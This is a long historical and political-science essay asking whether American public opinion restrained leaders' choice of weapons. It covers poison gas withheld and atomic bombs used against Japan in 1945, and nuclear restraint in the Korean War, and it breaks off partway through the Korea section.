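# Whether public opinion restrains leaders' choice of weapons in war

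## How public opinion could restrain a leader at war

Elected leaders at war choose weapons as well as objectives. The United States used atomic bombs against Japan but not poison gas. It has fought several wars since without using nuclear weapons, though it dropped enormous quantities of conventional bombs. Historians and political scientists disagree about how much voters influence such choices, and the same question now arises over AI systems that select targets.

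A leader's restraint can match the public's preference without either causing the other. A president who thinks a weapon useless will not use it whatever the polls show, and one who finds it repugnant may have grown up with the same morals as the voters. Leaders can also influence public opinion. Aldrich, Gelpi and colleagues (2006), in *Foreign Policy and the Electoral Connection*, a review of more than 50 years of research, describe voters taking cues from politicians about which military missions to support, and politicians relying on their own impressions of the voters.

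When the public agrees with a leader's use of a weapon, it is just as unclear whether opinion influenced the choice. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) reports that 80 percent of Americans surveyed after the Second World War supported the atomic bombings. But the public had not known about the bomb programme, so Truman could at most have guessed that they would approve.

Public opinion constrains a leader, in the strict sense, when the leader would have used a weapon, or used it in a certain way, but doesn't because of what voters think or what the leader expects them to think. Holding back because of a general's doubts, an ally's protest or the leader's own scruples does not count as constraint by public opinion.

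### Routes from voters to a decision

Elections are the most obvious way for public opinion to restrain a leader. Aldrich and colleagues argue that opinions on foreign policy affect votes only if citizens hold coherent views, have them in mind when they vote, and can choose between candidates who differ. American candidates seldom differed much during the early Cold War, because both parties accepted the containment of the Soviet Union. In 1968 voters saw so little difference between Richard Nixon and Hubert Humphrey on Vietnam that they had little basis for a choice. In 1972 George McGovern promised to bring the troops home within six months, and Vietnam influenced the vote more than any other issue. Nixon still won in a landslide, so a clear choice between candidates does not guarantee that voters will favor restraint.

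Elections can also restrain leaders through selection, when voters choose a leader who already shares their views. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson attacked Barry Goldwater for an alleged willingness to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. If that won Johnson votes, the electorate affected nuclear policy without Johnson having to give way to it. Under responsiveness, by contrast, a leader already in office adjusts a decision to what the public wants. Minutes of a president's meetings can reveal responsiveness but not selection, because selection happens at the election, before those meetings begin.

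A leader may also act on a guess about how voters will respond later. This is called anticipated reaction, and it can occur without a poll or protest. The political scientist V. O. Key compared the public to a system of dikes that channels policy, and James Rosenau compared it to a slumbering giant that leaders try not to wake. Even a wrong guess can restrain a leader. American officials concluded from Lebanon in the 1980s and Somalia in the 1990s that the public would not tolerate even a few casualties, and that belief shaped policy towards Rwanda, Bosnia and Kosovo. Yet research that Aldrich and colleagues cite found that support for the missions in Lebanon and Somalia had not automatically collapsed when soldiers died. Support began to fall when the missions changed from humanitarian work to intervention, and divisions among politicians reduced it further.

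Public opinion can restrain even a president who does not care about polls, because Congress must approve the money for a war. Members who fear their constituents can forbid spending on a particular operation, as they did over Indochina in the 1970s. This process is slow, and it works only on operations that Congress knows about.

Finally, advisers tell the leader what they think public opinion is, and their impression may be third-hand. Steven Kull and I. M. Destler found in 1999 that many members of Congress distrusted polls and relied on the press and on vocal groups of constituents. Administration officials in turn relied on Congress.

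### Five conditions

For voters to restrain a particular decision, whichever route their influence takes, five things have to be true.

1. Voters must know of the decision. Eisenhower's advance permission for commanders to use nuclear weapons stayed secret for decades.
2. They must object to it. In a survey from the Vietnam War that Sidney Verba and colleagues published in 1967, 81 percent of Americans opposed withdrawing the troops, so a president who kept them there had no majority to fear on that point.
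3. They must be able to punish the leader in time. A second-term American president will never face the voters again.
4. The leader must perceive the objection. Kull and Destler found policymakers badly mistaken about what Americans thought of the United Nations and humanitarian intervention.
5. The leader must give the objection more weight than the expected military gain. A State Department official who was asked about the public's influence replied, "to Hell with public opinion."

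A leader's expectations can substitute for some of these conditions. For example, a leader who expects a secret to leak may behave as though voters already knew it. If one of the five conditions plainly fails and anticipation does not make up for it, voters did not restrain the decision. Even if all five hold, voters may not have restrained it, because the generals' objections might have settled the matter anyway.

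### Rival explanations of restraint

Most of the argument about why leaders hold back concerns nuclear weapons, although the same explanations fit gas or landmines with small changes.

The standard explanation for why leaders do not use nuclear weapons is strategic calculation. In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) distinguish several such calculations. A leader may judge that the weapon offers no military advantage in the circumstances, or may fear retaliation, depending on how much damage the enemy could do and how credible its threat is. An enemy without nuclear weapons may still have a patron that has them. A leader may also worry that using the bomb once could make its use in later crises more likely. Realists, who explain what states do by power and material interest, think such reasons are enough to explain restraint.

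Tannenwald disagrees. The United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, or against Iraq in 1991, though neither enemy could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. This suggests that fear of retaliation does not explain the restraint, but it is weaker evidence against the possibility that nuclear weapons would not have been useful. In the 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald uses the Iraqi case to address that possibility, arguing that a small nuclear weapon would have been useful against troops in the desert and would have killed few civilians.

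Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the movement against nuclear weapons, argues in the History News Network's *What Has Prevented Nuclear War?* that peace groups and public revulsion made presidents from Truman to Reagan step back from nuclear war. The evidence for this strong claim is uneven. The private documents of the time that Wittner quotes, from the Truman and Eisenhower administrations, concern opinion in Britain, in Asia or in the world at large. The testimony about American opinion comes from later recollections, including those of Nixon, former secretary of state Dean Rusk and former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy.

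The difference between domestic and foreign opinion matters because foreigners do not vote in American elections, and the two publics can disagree. *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (Schwartz 2024) cites NSC 68, the 1950 paper that shaped much of American Cold War strategy. Its drafters expected Americans to rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, but thought a larger share of people abroad, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just.

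Tannenwald's own explanation is the nuclear taboo, a belief that using nuclear weapons first is morally prohibited, held so strongly that leaders do not simply weigh the advantages and disadvantages of using them. The taboo is this belief, not the record of non-use. Tannenwald claims that nobody can explain the whole pattern of non-use without the taboo, but not that the taboo explains most of it. According to Schwartz, scholars who believe in a strong norm think it works through decision-makers' consciences, domestic opinion and world opinion. Only domestic opinion is a constraint by voters. A leader whose conscience forbids a weapon would not choose it, whatever voters thought.

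Over decades, it becomes harder to separate public constraint on leaders from leaders' own reluctance. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, traces the taboo on using nuclear weapons partly to antinuclear campaigners, who promoted it despite long resistance from the American government. As late as 1956, Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the world to come to accept the use of nuclear weapons. If campaigners changed what later presidents could contemplate, citizens had a large effect on nuclear policy without constraining any of those presidents in the strict sense.

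T. V. Paul argues that there is a tradition of not using nuclear weapons, which is weaker than a taboo. As The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* summarises his argument, the consequences of a nuclear strike are so horrendous that any state that carried one out would badly damage its reputation, so nuclear powers deter themselves. A tradition leaves more room for exceptions than a taboo does, since a desperate enough leader might decide that a strike was worth the damage to the state's reputation.

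Minutes, memoranda and diaries should contain different evidence depending on which explanation is right. Tannenwald devised tests for material calculation and for the taboo, and similar tests can be derived for the other explanations.

| Explanation | What officials should be discussing in private | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic calculation | Targets, stockpiles, escalation, retaliation, the loss of allies | Officials agree that the weapon would work at little risk, and the leader still refuses |
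| Leaders' consciences | Statements that use is simply wrong, or no discussion at all | Officials mention moral objections only as other people's |
| Domestic opinion | Polls, protests, Congress, the next election | Officials ignore voters, or expect them to approve |
| World opinion | Reactions of allied and neutral governments and their publics | The leader goes ahead despite strong protests from abroad |
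| Reputation and precedent | What other states would later expect or do | Officials treat the case as a single event with no sequel |

The rows overlap, since losing an ally is a strategic loss and also a sign of opinion abroad. Tannenwald concedes that domestic opinion is ambiguous too. A leader may weigh it only as a risk of political damage, or it may be what allows moral values to influence policy at all. Another test is who bore the burden of proof. In 1945 it fell on the few officials who doubted that using the atomic bomb was wise, and in later wars it fell on anyone who proposed using one.

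### Earlier research on opinion and foreign policy

Scholars were arguing about the public's influence on foreign policy long before they ran survey experiments about nuclear weapons. In the 1950s Walter Lippmann and Gabriel Almond thought the public too ignorant and moody to be a safe guide. Polling during and after the Vietnam War undermined that view, and scholars began to ask whether governments followed public opinion.

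In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy from 1935 to 1979. The two often moved together, especially when the shift in opinion was large and stable and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, though they warned against reading too much democratic responsiveness into the result.

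Benjamin Page later reached a bleaker conclusion about the public's influence on foreign policy. *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (Jacobs and Page 2005) used three decades of surveys to test whose preferences best accounted for those that policymakers expressed. Internationally oriented business leaders had the largest effect, followed by experts. Labor had a smaller effect, and the general public had considerably less than business or experts, except under particular conditions. *A Disconnect Between Foreign Policymakers and the Public?*, a 2006 working paper by Page and Jacobs, compared officials' and the public's answers to 1,153 identically worded questions from 1974 to 2002. The two groups differed by ten percentage points or more on 73 percent of the questions, and a majority of officials opposed a majority of the public on 26 percent.

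These results conflict less than they seem to, because Page and Shapiro tracked what the government did, while the later work tracked what officials wanted. Those officials were also more often members of Congress and mid-level bureaucrats than people around the president. Constraint also requires a gap in preferences, since a leader who agrees with the voters has nothing to give up. The surveys cannot show how often officials gave way to public opinion.

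In *Who Governs?*, Druckman and Jacobs found from presidential archives that presidents largely ignored most citizens in favour of affluent and well-connected insiders. Presidents often disregarded the public on policies that never drew much public attention, and many choices of weapon attract little attention.

Presidents also differ in how much they think public opinion should matter. Foyle's *Counting the Public In* sorts postwar presidents by whether they thought public input desirable and whether they thought a policy needed public support to succeed. Clinton believed both. Carter wanted the input but thought he could do without the support. Eisenhower and the elder Bush did not seek the public's advice but thought a policy needed its backing. Reagan believed neither. Foyle's classification of Reagan fits poorly with Wittner's account, in which a worldwide antinuclear uprising pushed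 Reagan into declaring that a nuclear war must never be fought. Either Reagan yielded to the public more than those beliefs would suggest, or the declaration had other sources.

Elizabeth Saunders argues in *The Insiders' Game* (2024) that the audience that matters most in decisions about war is a small group of legislators, military leaders and senior officials. In her view, voters still matter, but largely through these insiders. Voters learn that something is wrong when insiders object in public, so a leader who keeps the insiders' support may never face objections from voters.

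### Why the archives are hard to read

None of these researchers observed a leader choosing a weapon during a war. Experiments on voters, legislators and officials come closer, but the wars in them are hypothetical. Historians who study real wars depend on the written record.

Leaders have reasons to cite public opinion whether or not it influenced them. A president who doubts a general's plan can say that the public would not accept it, which is more tactful than calling the plan foolish. Goddard and Larkin criticise much recent work for treating norms as fixed constraints, when people also invoke them to justify strategies they already prefer. Memoirs are even less reliable on this point, because a former official may prefer to be remembered as humane, or as constrained by voters, rather than as short of useful options.

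An option that nobody proposes leaves no written record. As Tannenwald observes, a fully accepted taboo may become an assumption that officials share but never voice. Officials would also say nothing if they all thought the weapon useless, or if the political danger were too obvious to mention. According to the official history, when Britain was deciding how to respond in the Falklands in 1982, officials may have briefly listed a nuclear option among the choices for ministers before someone struck it out. Any of the explanations in the table could account for such a deletion.

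The best evidence comes from private complaints made at the time by people who wanted the weapon. Tannenwald gives weight to officials who believed in the taboo's force and resented it, because they had no motive to invent an obstacle to their own plans. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, was close to being such an official. According to minutes quoted by Wittner, he told the National Security Council in May 1957 that world opinion was "not yet ready" for the general use of nuclear weapons, and hoped that this would change. This is good evidence that opinion abroad restrained leaders, but to show that voters did too, a historian would want a similar complaint about the American public.

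## The war against Japan: poison gas withheld, atomic bombs used

By 1945 the United States had produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents, eighteen times as much as Japan, according to the historian Barton Bernstein in American Heritage's *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985). American forces used none of it in battle, but in August 1945 they destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs. The voters and the enemy were the same in both cases, so if public opinion determined which weapons American leaders used, it should help explain why they withheld gas but used atomic bombs.

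The comparison is imperfect. Gas and atomic bombs differed in military value. Franklin Roosevelt set the policy on gas, but the atomic bomb became available only after he died in April 1945 and Harry Truman became president. Americans had also held opinions about gas since the First World War, while almost none of them knew that anyone was building an atomic bomb.

### Roosevelt's promise not to use gas first

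The United States had signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which outlawed gas warfare, but the Senate had never ratified it, so no treaty bound the country. Every peacetime president since Warren Harding had nonetheless called gas immoral and promised to respect the agreement. Soon after Pearl Harbor, Secretary of State Cordell Hull proposed saying so again in public. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, objected that a statement might set off a moral and political debate among voters, which would delay the production of gas and make the country look weak.

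Roosevelt (1942), in *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*, nevertheless threatened Japan with retaliation in kind if it continued to use gas in China. On 8 June 1943 he promised that the United States would under no circumstances use gas unless its enemies used it first, and said that the general opinion of civilised mankind had outlawed such weapons. In the same statement he threatened full and swift retaliation, and a New Zealand newspaper put that threat in its headline (Papers Past, *Gas Warfare*).

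Roosevelt seems to have meant his moral objection to gas. Reports of Japanese gas attacks in China kept arriving, and he could have used them as a pretext for using gas himself. Instead, he and his advisers correctly attributed the attacks to local commanders. Bernstein concludes that Roosevelt's caution and moral inclinations reinforced each other. If so, voters did not constrain him in the strict sense, because he did not want to use gas anyway. His appeal to civilised opinion also referred to a consensus among nations, of which American voters were only a small part.

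The pledge affected more than Roosevelt's own decisions. Some military planners, knowing his views, never seriously considered starting gas warfare, so the Army put less pressure on him to reconsider. The public could also hold the government to the pledge. A successor who wanted to use gas would have had to break it openly or invent a Japanese attack.

### Calls for gas after Tarawa

The Marines suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days when they took the small Pacific atoll of Tarawa in November 1943. Major General William Porter, who ran the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, then urged the Army to start using gas. He argued that it would shorten the war and that the Japanese could not retaliate with gas because the Americans controlled the air. Two newspapers agreed in an editorial headlined "We Should Have Used Gas At Tarawa." Time's *Should the U.S. Use Gas?* reported that sensitive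 citizens shuddered at the editorial. About three quarters of Americans opposed using gas first.

The Army turned Porter down for military reasons. Major General Thomas Handy of its Operations Division pointed out that using gas in the Pacific might provoke Germany to use it in Europe, where the Allies were preparing to land in France. After the war an Army expert estimated that German gas could have delayed the landings by six months. Handy's argument, as Bernstein reports it, did not depend on what Americans thought of gas.

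In Britain, Winston Churchill wanted to use gas but did not get his way. When German flying bombs began to hit England in June 1944, he asked for a cold-blooded study of drenching German cities with gas. He thought moral objections absurd, and compared changing attitudes towards weapons to changing fashions in skirt length. His military advisers replied that gas would divert aircraft from more effective bombing, would not be decisive and would probably bring devastating retaliation. Churchill gave in, complaining privately that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time."

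Churchill's complaint mentions moral opposition as well as military advice, but it is weak evidence about voters. He had earlier complained of "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists", so some of the parsons may have been officers, and the written advice that stopped him was military.

### The Army's proposals of 1945

American opposition to gas weakened as casualties rose. Gallup asked people whether they would approve of gassing the Japanese if it would shorten the war. According to the National WWII Museum, 75 percent disapproved in September 1944, 65 percent in March 1945 and 54 percent in June, after months of fighting on Okinawa. The question included a benefit of using gas but no drawback, such as Japanese retaliation, so these figures may understate the opposition.

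Senior officers became interested in gas over the same months. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, considered using it on Okinawa before the invasion. Marshall later said British fear of German retaliation was the main reason the Army did not. That reason disappeared when Germany surrendered in May. General Joseph Stilwell recommended gas for the invasion of Japan and thought the Army could avoid the stigma by attacking only military targets. General Douglas MacArthur saw no reason against using any kind of gas immediately.

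On 29 May Marshall proposed to Stimson that they saturate the last pockets of Japanese resistance, possibly with mustard gas, to sicken the defenders until they could no longer fight. Marshall admitted that public opinion might be a problem but thought it manageable, since he considered gas no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers. In early June the Operations Division made the same case in writing, arguing that a "program of education" would overcome the public's "prejudice" and that there was already considerable demand for gas.

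Officers who wanted to use gas against Japan named the American public, in secret, as an obstacle. But they considered it a small one, and expected to change voters' minds rather than give up the plan. John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, wanted to reconsider the policy because he worried that rising casualties might create public pressure to use gas.

Marshall apparently never took the proposal to Truman, though the planners had suggested that Truman discuss gas with Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July. The Army Air Forces preferred to keep bombing cities, and the Navy had its own plan to win by bombing and blockade. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, replied sharply to Marshall on 20 June that Roosevelt had ruled out using gas first. Leahy had told Roosevelt in 1944 that gas and germ warfare would violate Christian ethics and the laws of war.

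### Four explanations for restraint

Roosevelt's aversion to gas explains American policy well up to his death in April 1945. Afterward his aversion mattered only through the pledge and through advisers such as Leahy. Fear of retaliation explains why the Army rejected Porter's plan, and perhaps why Marshall did not press for gas on Okinawa. That fear was much weaker after Germany's defeat, though the Army still expected limited Japanese retaliation, especially against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. Neither explanation fully covers the summer of 1945, but that period was short, and the invasion for which the Army wanted gas was not due until November.

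In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), a book mainly about British and German restraint, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues that each armed service has settled beliefs about how to win wars and neglects weapons that do not fit them. Its lack of preparation then becomes a further reason not to use those weapons. The American Navy and air force fit this account. Admiral Ernest King thought that no chemical weapon matched high explosive "hit for hit and pound for pound", and the air generals believed in bombing. The Army fits it less well, because its Chemical Warfare Service had grown from about 500 people in the mid-1930s to more than 60,000 in 1942, and by 1945 Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, wanted to use gas. Gas is difficult to use on a battlefield, but Bernstein noted in *Poison Gas*, a later exchange with a reader, that the difficulties did not seem to trouble Marshall or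 MacArthur.

Richard Price, another political scientist, emphasises stigma. *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) argues that gas acquired its special status through a particular political history, including a ban on gas shells agreed before the First World War, and not through its cruelty alone. The 1945 documents support Price on one point, since even officers who wanted gas felt obliged to argue that it was no worse than weapons already in use. Nobody in the Army had to make that case for napalm, although American bombers were burning Japanese cities with it. Voters made a similar distinction, largely accepting the burning of cities while most objected to gassing soldiers.

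Stigma and public opinion are hard to separate here, because presidents, admirals and voters all felt the same stigma. It meant that using gas needed a strong justification, and Marshall argued only that gas would be useful, not that it was necessary. Opposition from the other services then made it easy to drop the matter. Voters' disapproval probably made a reversal less attractive, but the records do not show that it was decisive.

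### A bomb that voters had not heard of

The atomic bomb faced no such barrier. Tannenwald dates the origins of the nuclear taboo to the years after 1945, so officials that summer had no established rule against nuclear weapons. The public could not object to a secret project, and most members of Congress did not know what they were funding. Truman himself did not learn the project's full scope until 25 April, almost two weeks after he took office, when Stimson and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, briefed him. Groves came in by the back door to avoid reporters.

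Historians disagree about whether Truman made a decision at all. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, sets out their positions. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think Truman made a real choice between kinds of diplomacy and warfare. Bernstein thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris describes the decision as one "not to override previous plans". If Bernstein or Norris is right, public opinion would have had little opportunity to change Truman's mind, even if the public had known about the bomb.

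The scientists who worked on the bomb were the people best placed to object. In June a committee in Chicago under the physicist James Franck recommended demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island before any attack on Japan. Its report compared the bomb with poison gas. The United States had large stocks of gas but had not used them, and polls showed that Americans would disapprove of using them even to shorten the war. The committee doubted that Americans would support being the first to use atomic weapons if they understood the effects.

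This was a guess, since the scientists were forbidden to consult the public. Officials had little reason to fear that the disagreement would become public, and Groves kept Leo Szilard, one of the report's main contributors, under surveillance. A scientific panel that included Robert Oppenheimer advised early military use. Szilard then organised a petition to Truman, which about 68 scientists signed, but Truman left for Potsdam and never saw it.

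### How domestic opinion favoured force

Domestic opinion still affected the end of the war, mainly through the terms the United States offered Japan. The Allies demanded unconditional surrender, but several officials, including Stimson, McCloy and Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, wanted to tell the Japanese that they could keep their emperor. They thought Japan might otherwise fight on. The difficulty was how the American public would react. On 26 June, Stimson, Grew and the secretary of the navy discussed how a warning to Japan would affect domestic and world opinion, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Committee of Three* (1945). Three days later McCloy wrote that a promise about the emperor might cause "repercussions at home", but that those who knew Japan best saw little chance of Japan accepting the terms without it.

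Cordell Hull, by then retired, was more emphatic. On 16 July Grew (1945) cabled Hull's views to James Byrnes, the new secretary of state, who was at Potsdam with Truman. Hull described the offer as he thought the general public would interpret it, and warned that if it failed, "terrible political repercussions" would follow in the United States. Byrnes replied that the statement should be delayed and omit the commitment. Grew read this reply to Hull by telephone the next day, and noted at the time that Hull said he had thought carefully about "the political side".

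Hull and Byrnes had some grounds for anticipating a reaction. Surveys by the National Opinion Research Center found Americans consistently harsher towards the Japanese than towards the Germans on several questions about the peace. On 24 July, Stimson (1945) recorded in his diary a last attempt to have Truman reassure the Japanese about their dynasty. The Allies left the assurance out of the Potsdam Declaration, issued two days later.

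Fear of the voters therefore helped discourage a concession that might have ended the war sooner. But Burr judges that Byrnes was already inclined to reject the promise, and that Hull may have strengthened his resolve. General George Lincoln, an Army planner, opposed changing the terms on military grounds, because an apparent invitation to negotiate might prolong the war. Historians disagree about how much the promise would have achieved. Alperovitz thinks it offered a real alternative to the bomb, particularly if combined with a Soviet declaration of war. Herbert Bix thinks Japan's leaders would probably not have surrendered even with a guarantee.

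The project's cost created another political reason to use the bomb. In March 1945 Byrnes, then in charge of war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching two billion dollars and that failure would bring relentless investigation. Szilard later recalled Byrnes arguing in May that Congress would want results for its money. The warning to Roosevelt is the more reliable evidence, but it concerned a failure to produce a working bomb rather than a decision not to drop one. Szilard's account directly concerns using the bomb, but it is a later recollection by someone who opposed its use.

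There is no sign that the bomb's cost influenced Truman. Wellerstein reports in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Groves was relieved at the April briefing because Truman "did not show any concern" about the money. Byrnes expected Congress to ask questions after the war, and using the bomb would have made them easier to answer. It is therefore plausible that the cost discouraged second thoughts, but this does not show that anyone dropped the bomb to satisfy Congress.

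### Reputation and the choice of targets

Officials who had moral doubts mostly expressed them as worries about how the United States would look. On 29 May Marshall spoke of the "opprobrium" that careless use of the bomb might bring. He suggested attacking a purely military target first, such as a large naval base, and then manufacturing areas whose inhabitants had been warned. Two days later the Interim Committee, a group of senior advisers under Stimson, preferred a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. On 6 June Stimson told Truman that the area bombing of Japanese cities could damage the country's reputation. He also worried that it would leave no suitable target for the atomic bomb. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, wanted to warn Japan before the bomb was used so that the United States would remain a "great humanitarian nation".

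None of these men mentioned an election or a poll. Stimson's concern seems to have come more from conscience and world opinion, and it changed the list of targets but did not stop the attacks. He insisted on sparing Kyoto, the old imperial capital. On 24 July he recorded a strategic reason, that destroying the city might leave the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Soviet Union after the war.

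Truman seems to have understood the choice differently. He wrote in his diary on 25 July that "soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children", and that the target would be purely military. Bernstein and Richard Frank, among others, think that Truman either misunderstood the bomb's power or was deceiving himself. Wellerstein thinks that he was sincerely mistaken. The Next Big Idea Club's *What You May Not Know About Truman* summarises Wellerstein's account, in which Truman thought the decision about Kyoto was a choice between a city and a military base, and learned only on 8 August that Hiroshima was a city full of civilians. If Wellerstein is right, Truman himself lacked the information that voters would have needed to object.

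### The order of 10 August

Under the strike order of 25 July, commanders were to follow the first atomic bomb with others on the listed cities as soon as the bombs were ready. They needed no new decision from the president before attacking Nagasaki, and Wellerstein believes Truman had no warning of that attack. Bernstein and Sherwin have argued that closer control from Washington could have prevented the Nagasaki bombing.

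On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves told Marshall that another bomb would be ready to drop after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on the memorandum: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." Wellerstein (2018) explains in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* that this reversed the earlier arrangement, under which the military could drop each bomb as it became available. Truman now had to approve the next one personally, which began presidential control over the use of nuclear weapons.

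The best evidence of Truman's motive is the diary of Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, who attended that afternoon's cabinet meeting. According to Wallace, Truman said he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and he did not like the idea of killing "all those kids". The account is second-hand, but Wallace wrote it at the time and was describing a private meeting. Groves later tried to take credit for the halt, although documents from August show him hurrying to get the next bomb ready.

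Strategic calculation may also have contributed to the halt. Japan had offered to surrender that day on condition that the emperor kept his powers, and another atomic attack could have disrupted the negotiations. Truman's horror was probably genuine, but it led him only to suspend atomic attacks. A British telegram of 14 August shows him weighing a third one hours before the Japanese surrender reached him, according to Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog. Conventional raids on Japan continued after the halt.

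Fear of voters does not explain Truman's order to halt the atomic bombing. In a survey that began on the day of the order, 85 percent of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities (Gallup 2005). Truman could not yet have seen that result, but he had no reason to expect a public outcry against a third attack. Public opinion did come up at the cabinet meeting, but in connection with demands for "hard" surrender terms. The American reply neither accepted nor explicitly rejected Japan's condition about the emperor. This vagueness let Japanese leaders think the throne might survive and let Truman avoid an open concession.

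### The five conditions in 1945

| Condition | Poison gas | Atomic bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Voters know | Yes. Roosevelt's pledge was public and newspapers debated it | No, until the announcement after Hiroshima |
| Voters object | Yes, but by a shrinking majority | They could not object beforehand |
| Voters can punish in time | Roosevelt faced re-election in November 1944. The next national vote after that was in November 1946 | No national vote until November 1946 |
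| The leader perceives the objection | Army planners did. No record shows Truman considering it | Officials expected anger about lenient terms, not about the bomb |
| The objection outweighs the military gain | The planners thought it did not. Truman never had to decide | Truman had no public objection to weigh |

The atomic bombings do not meet the first condition, and anticipating the public's reaction did not restrain officials either. They expected the public to learn of the bomb eventually, but the political trouble they are known to have feared would have come from spending the money without a result or from letting Japan off lightly. Both fears made using the bomb more attractive.

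Gas comes closer to being a case of constraint by public opinion. Voters knew about it, a majority objected to its use, and the planners knew that. But public opinion did not stop a president who wanted to use gas. Roosevelt did not want to use it, and Truman never received the proposal. Bernstein thinks that openly reversing Roosevelt's pledge would have been politically dangerous for Truman, and Army planners doubted that they could conceal for long that a Japanese attack had been faked. These risks might plausibly have restrained Truman if Marshall had asked him to approve gas.

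The restraint might not have lasted. Disapproval of gas had fallen by 21 percentage points in nine months, and the invasion would have killed far more Americans. Bernstein suggests that if the war had continued into the winter, voters might have pushed the government to use gas, and Truman, who was less secure than Roosevelt and less committed to the pledge, might have agreed.

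## Korea, 1950–53: nuclear threats, no nuclear use and heavy conventional bombing

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and the United States led a United Nations force to the South's defence. That autumn, as the force advanced through the North, China sent in huge numbers of troops and drove it back. The front eventually settled near the middle of the peninsula and stayed there until an armistice in July 1953. Over those three years American bombers burned most of the North's cities, but neither Truman nor his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, used an atomic bomb.

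Korea is a fairer test of public opinion than Hiroshima. By 1950 Americans knew that the bomb existed and what it did to a city, and they voted in national elections in November of 1950 and 1952. Presidents had personally controlled the weapon since August 1945, so voters would have known whom to blame.

### Truman's press conference

On 30 November 1950, with UN troops in retreat, Truman told reporters that the United States would take whatever steps the military situation required. One of them asked whether that included the atomic bomb. Truman replied, "That includes every weapon that we have" (Truman Library, 1950, transcript). He said there had always been active consideration of its use, but he did not want to see it used. He called it a terrible weapon that should not be used on innocent men, women and children.

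When reporters returned to the subject a few minutes later, Truman made matters worse. He said that the military would have to decide whether to aim at military or civilian targets, and that the commander in the field, Douglas MacArthur, would have charge of the weapons. Later that day the White House explained that only the President could by law authorise the use of the bomb, that Truman had not done so, and that a field commander would control only its delivery.

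Members of Congress disagreed about the remark. The Charlotte News reported that Senator Owen Brewster of Maine urged Truman to use the bomb against troop concentrations and ammunition dumps. The remark caused alarm in Britain, and the prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to urge Truman not to use the bomb in Korea. Truman privately told Attlee that he would consult Britain first, but Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, kept that promise out of the final communiqué, which expressed only Truman's hope that world conditions would never call for the bomb and his wish to keep Attlee informed.

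Truman said that he abhorred the bomb in the same answer that caused the trouble. This counts against the suggestion in *Containing the Atom* (Pauly, 2010) that he could not say how much he abhorred it without weakening its value as a deterrent against the Soviet Union. Nothing in the transcript suggests that he was about to order an attack. Attlee's visit may have strengthened Truman's reluctance, but Truman had not already decided on a strike.

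### Opinion abroad and at home

In April 1950, two months before the war, NSC-68 predicted that a nuclear war with the Soviet Union would raise more doubts abroad than at home, though it said many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Korea was a different kind of war, but officials again worried more about foreign opinion. On 4 November 1950 Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff and had led the drafting of NSC-68, advised Acheson against using the bomb in Korea. As Pauly recounts, Nitze thought the bomb could be effective against purely military targets and would do little harm to civilians, but that using it would have worldwide repercussions and could leave the United States in a poor moral position. Wittner's article for the History News Network quotes a warning by the State Department's Far East specialist that revulsion would spread throughout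 Asia and that American influence there would almost disappear. American intelligence also reported widespread popular alarm in Britain.

American opinion was more divided, and answers depended heavily on the question. Gallup asked about the bomb several times in 1950 and 1951. Frog in Well's *1950 Gallup Poll on Chinese Troops in Korea* (2006) reproduces the record of the survey that began three days after Truman's press conference.

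| Date | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 August 1950 | Whether the United States should use the atom bomb in Korea | 28% should, 60% should not, 12% no opinion |
| 3–8 December 1950 | If China keeps sending hundreds of thousands of troops, "what do you think we should do?" | 26% use the bomb if necessary, 29% withdraw completely, 24% intensify the fight against China, 1% do not use the bomb or use it only as a last resort |
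| 1951 | Whether UN forces should use the atom bomb "on enemy military targets in Korea" | 40% yes, another 10% yes with qualifications |
| 11–16 November 1951 | What the United States should do next in the war | 9% use the bomb, 27% intensify the fighting, 20% end the war without saying how |

These figures do not form a trend, because the questions differed. In the surveys of December 1950 and November 1951 people answered in their own words, so the 26 percent who named the bomb in December had thought of it without prompting. The other 74 percent did not necessarily oppose it. The 1951 question about military targets was worded more favorably to the bomb than the August 1950 question, and Gallup could not tell whether the wording or a real change in opinion produced the higher support.

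A clear majority therefore objected to the bomb in August 1950, but the later surveys show no such clear opposition. Most Americans also did not reject the weapon in general. In another 1951 survey, 67 percent said that the United States should drop an atomic bomb first in an all-out war with Russia, while 20 percent would use one only if Russia had done so (Gallup).

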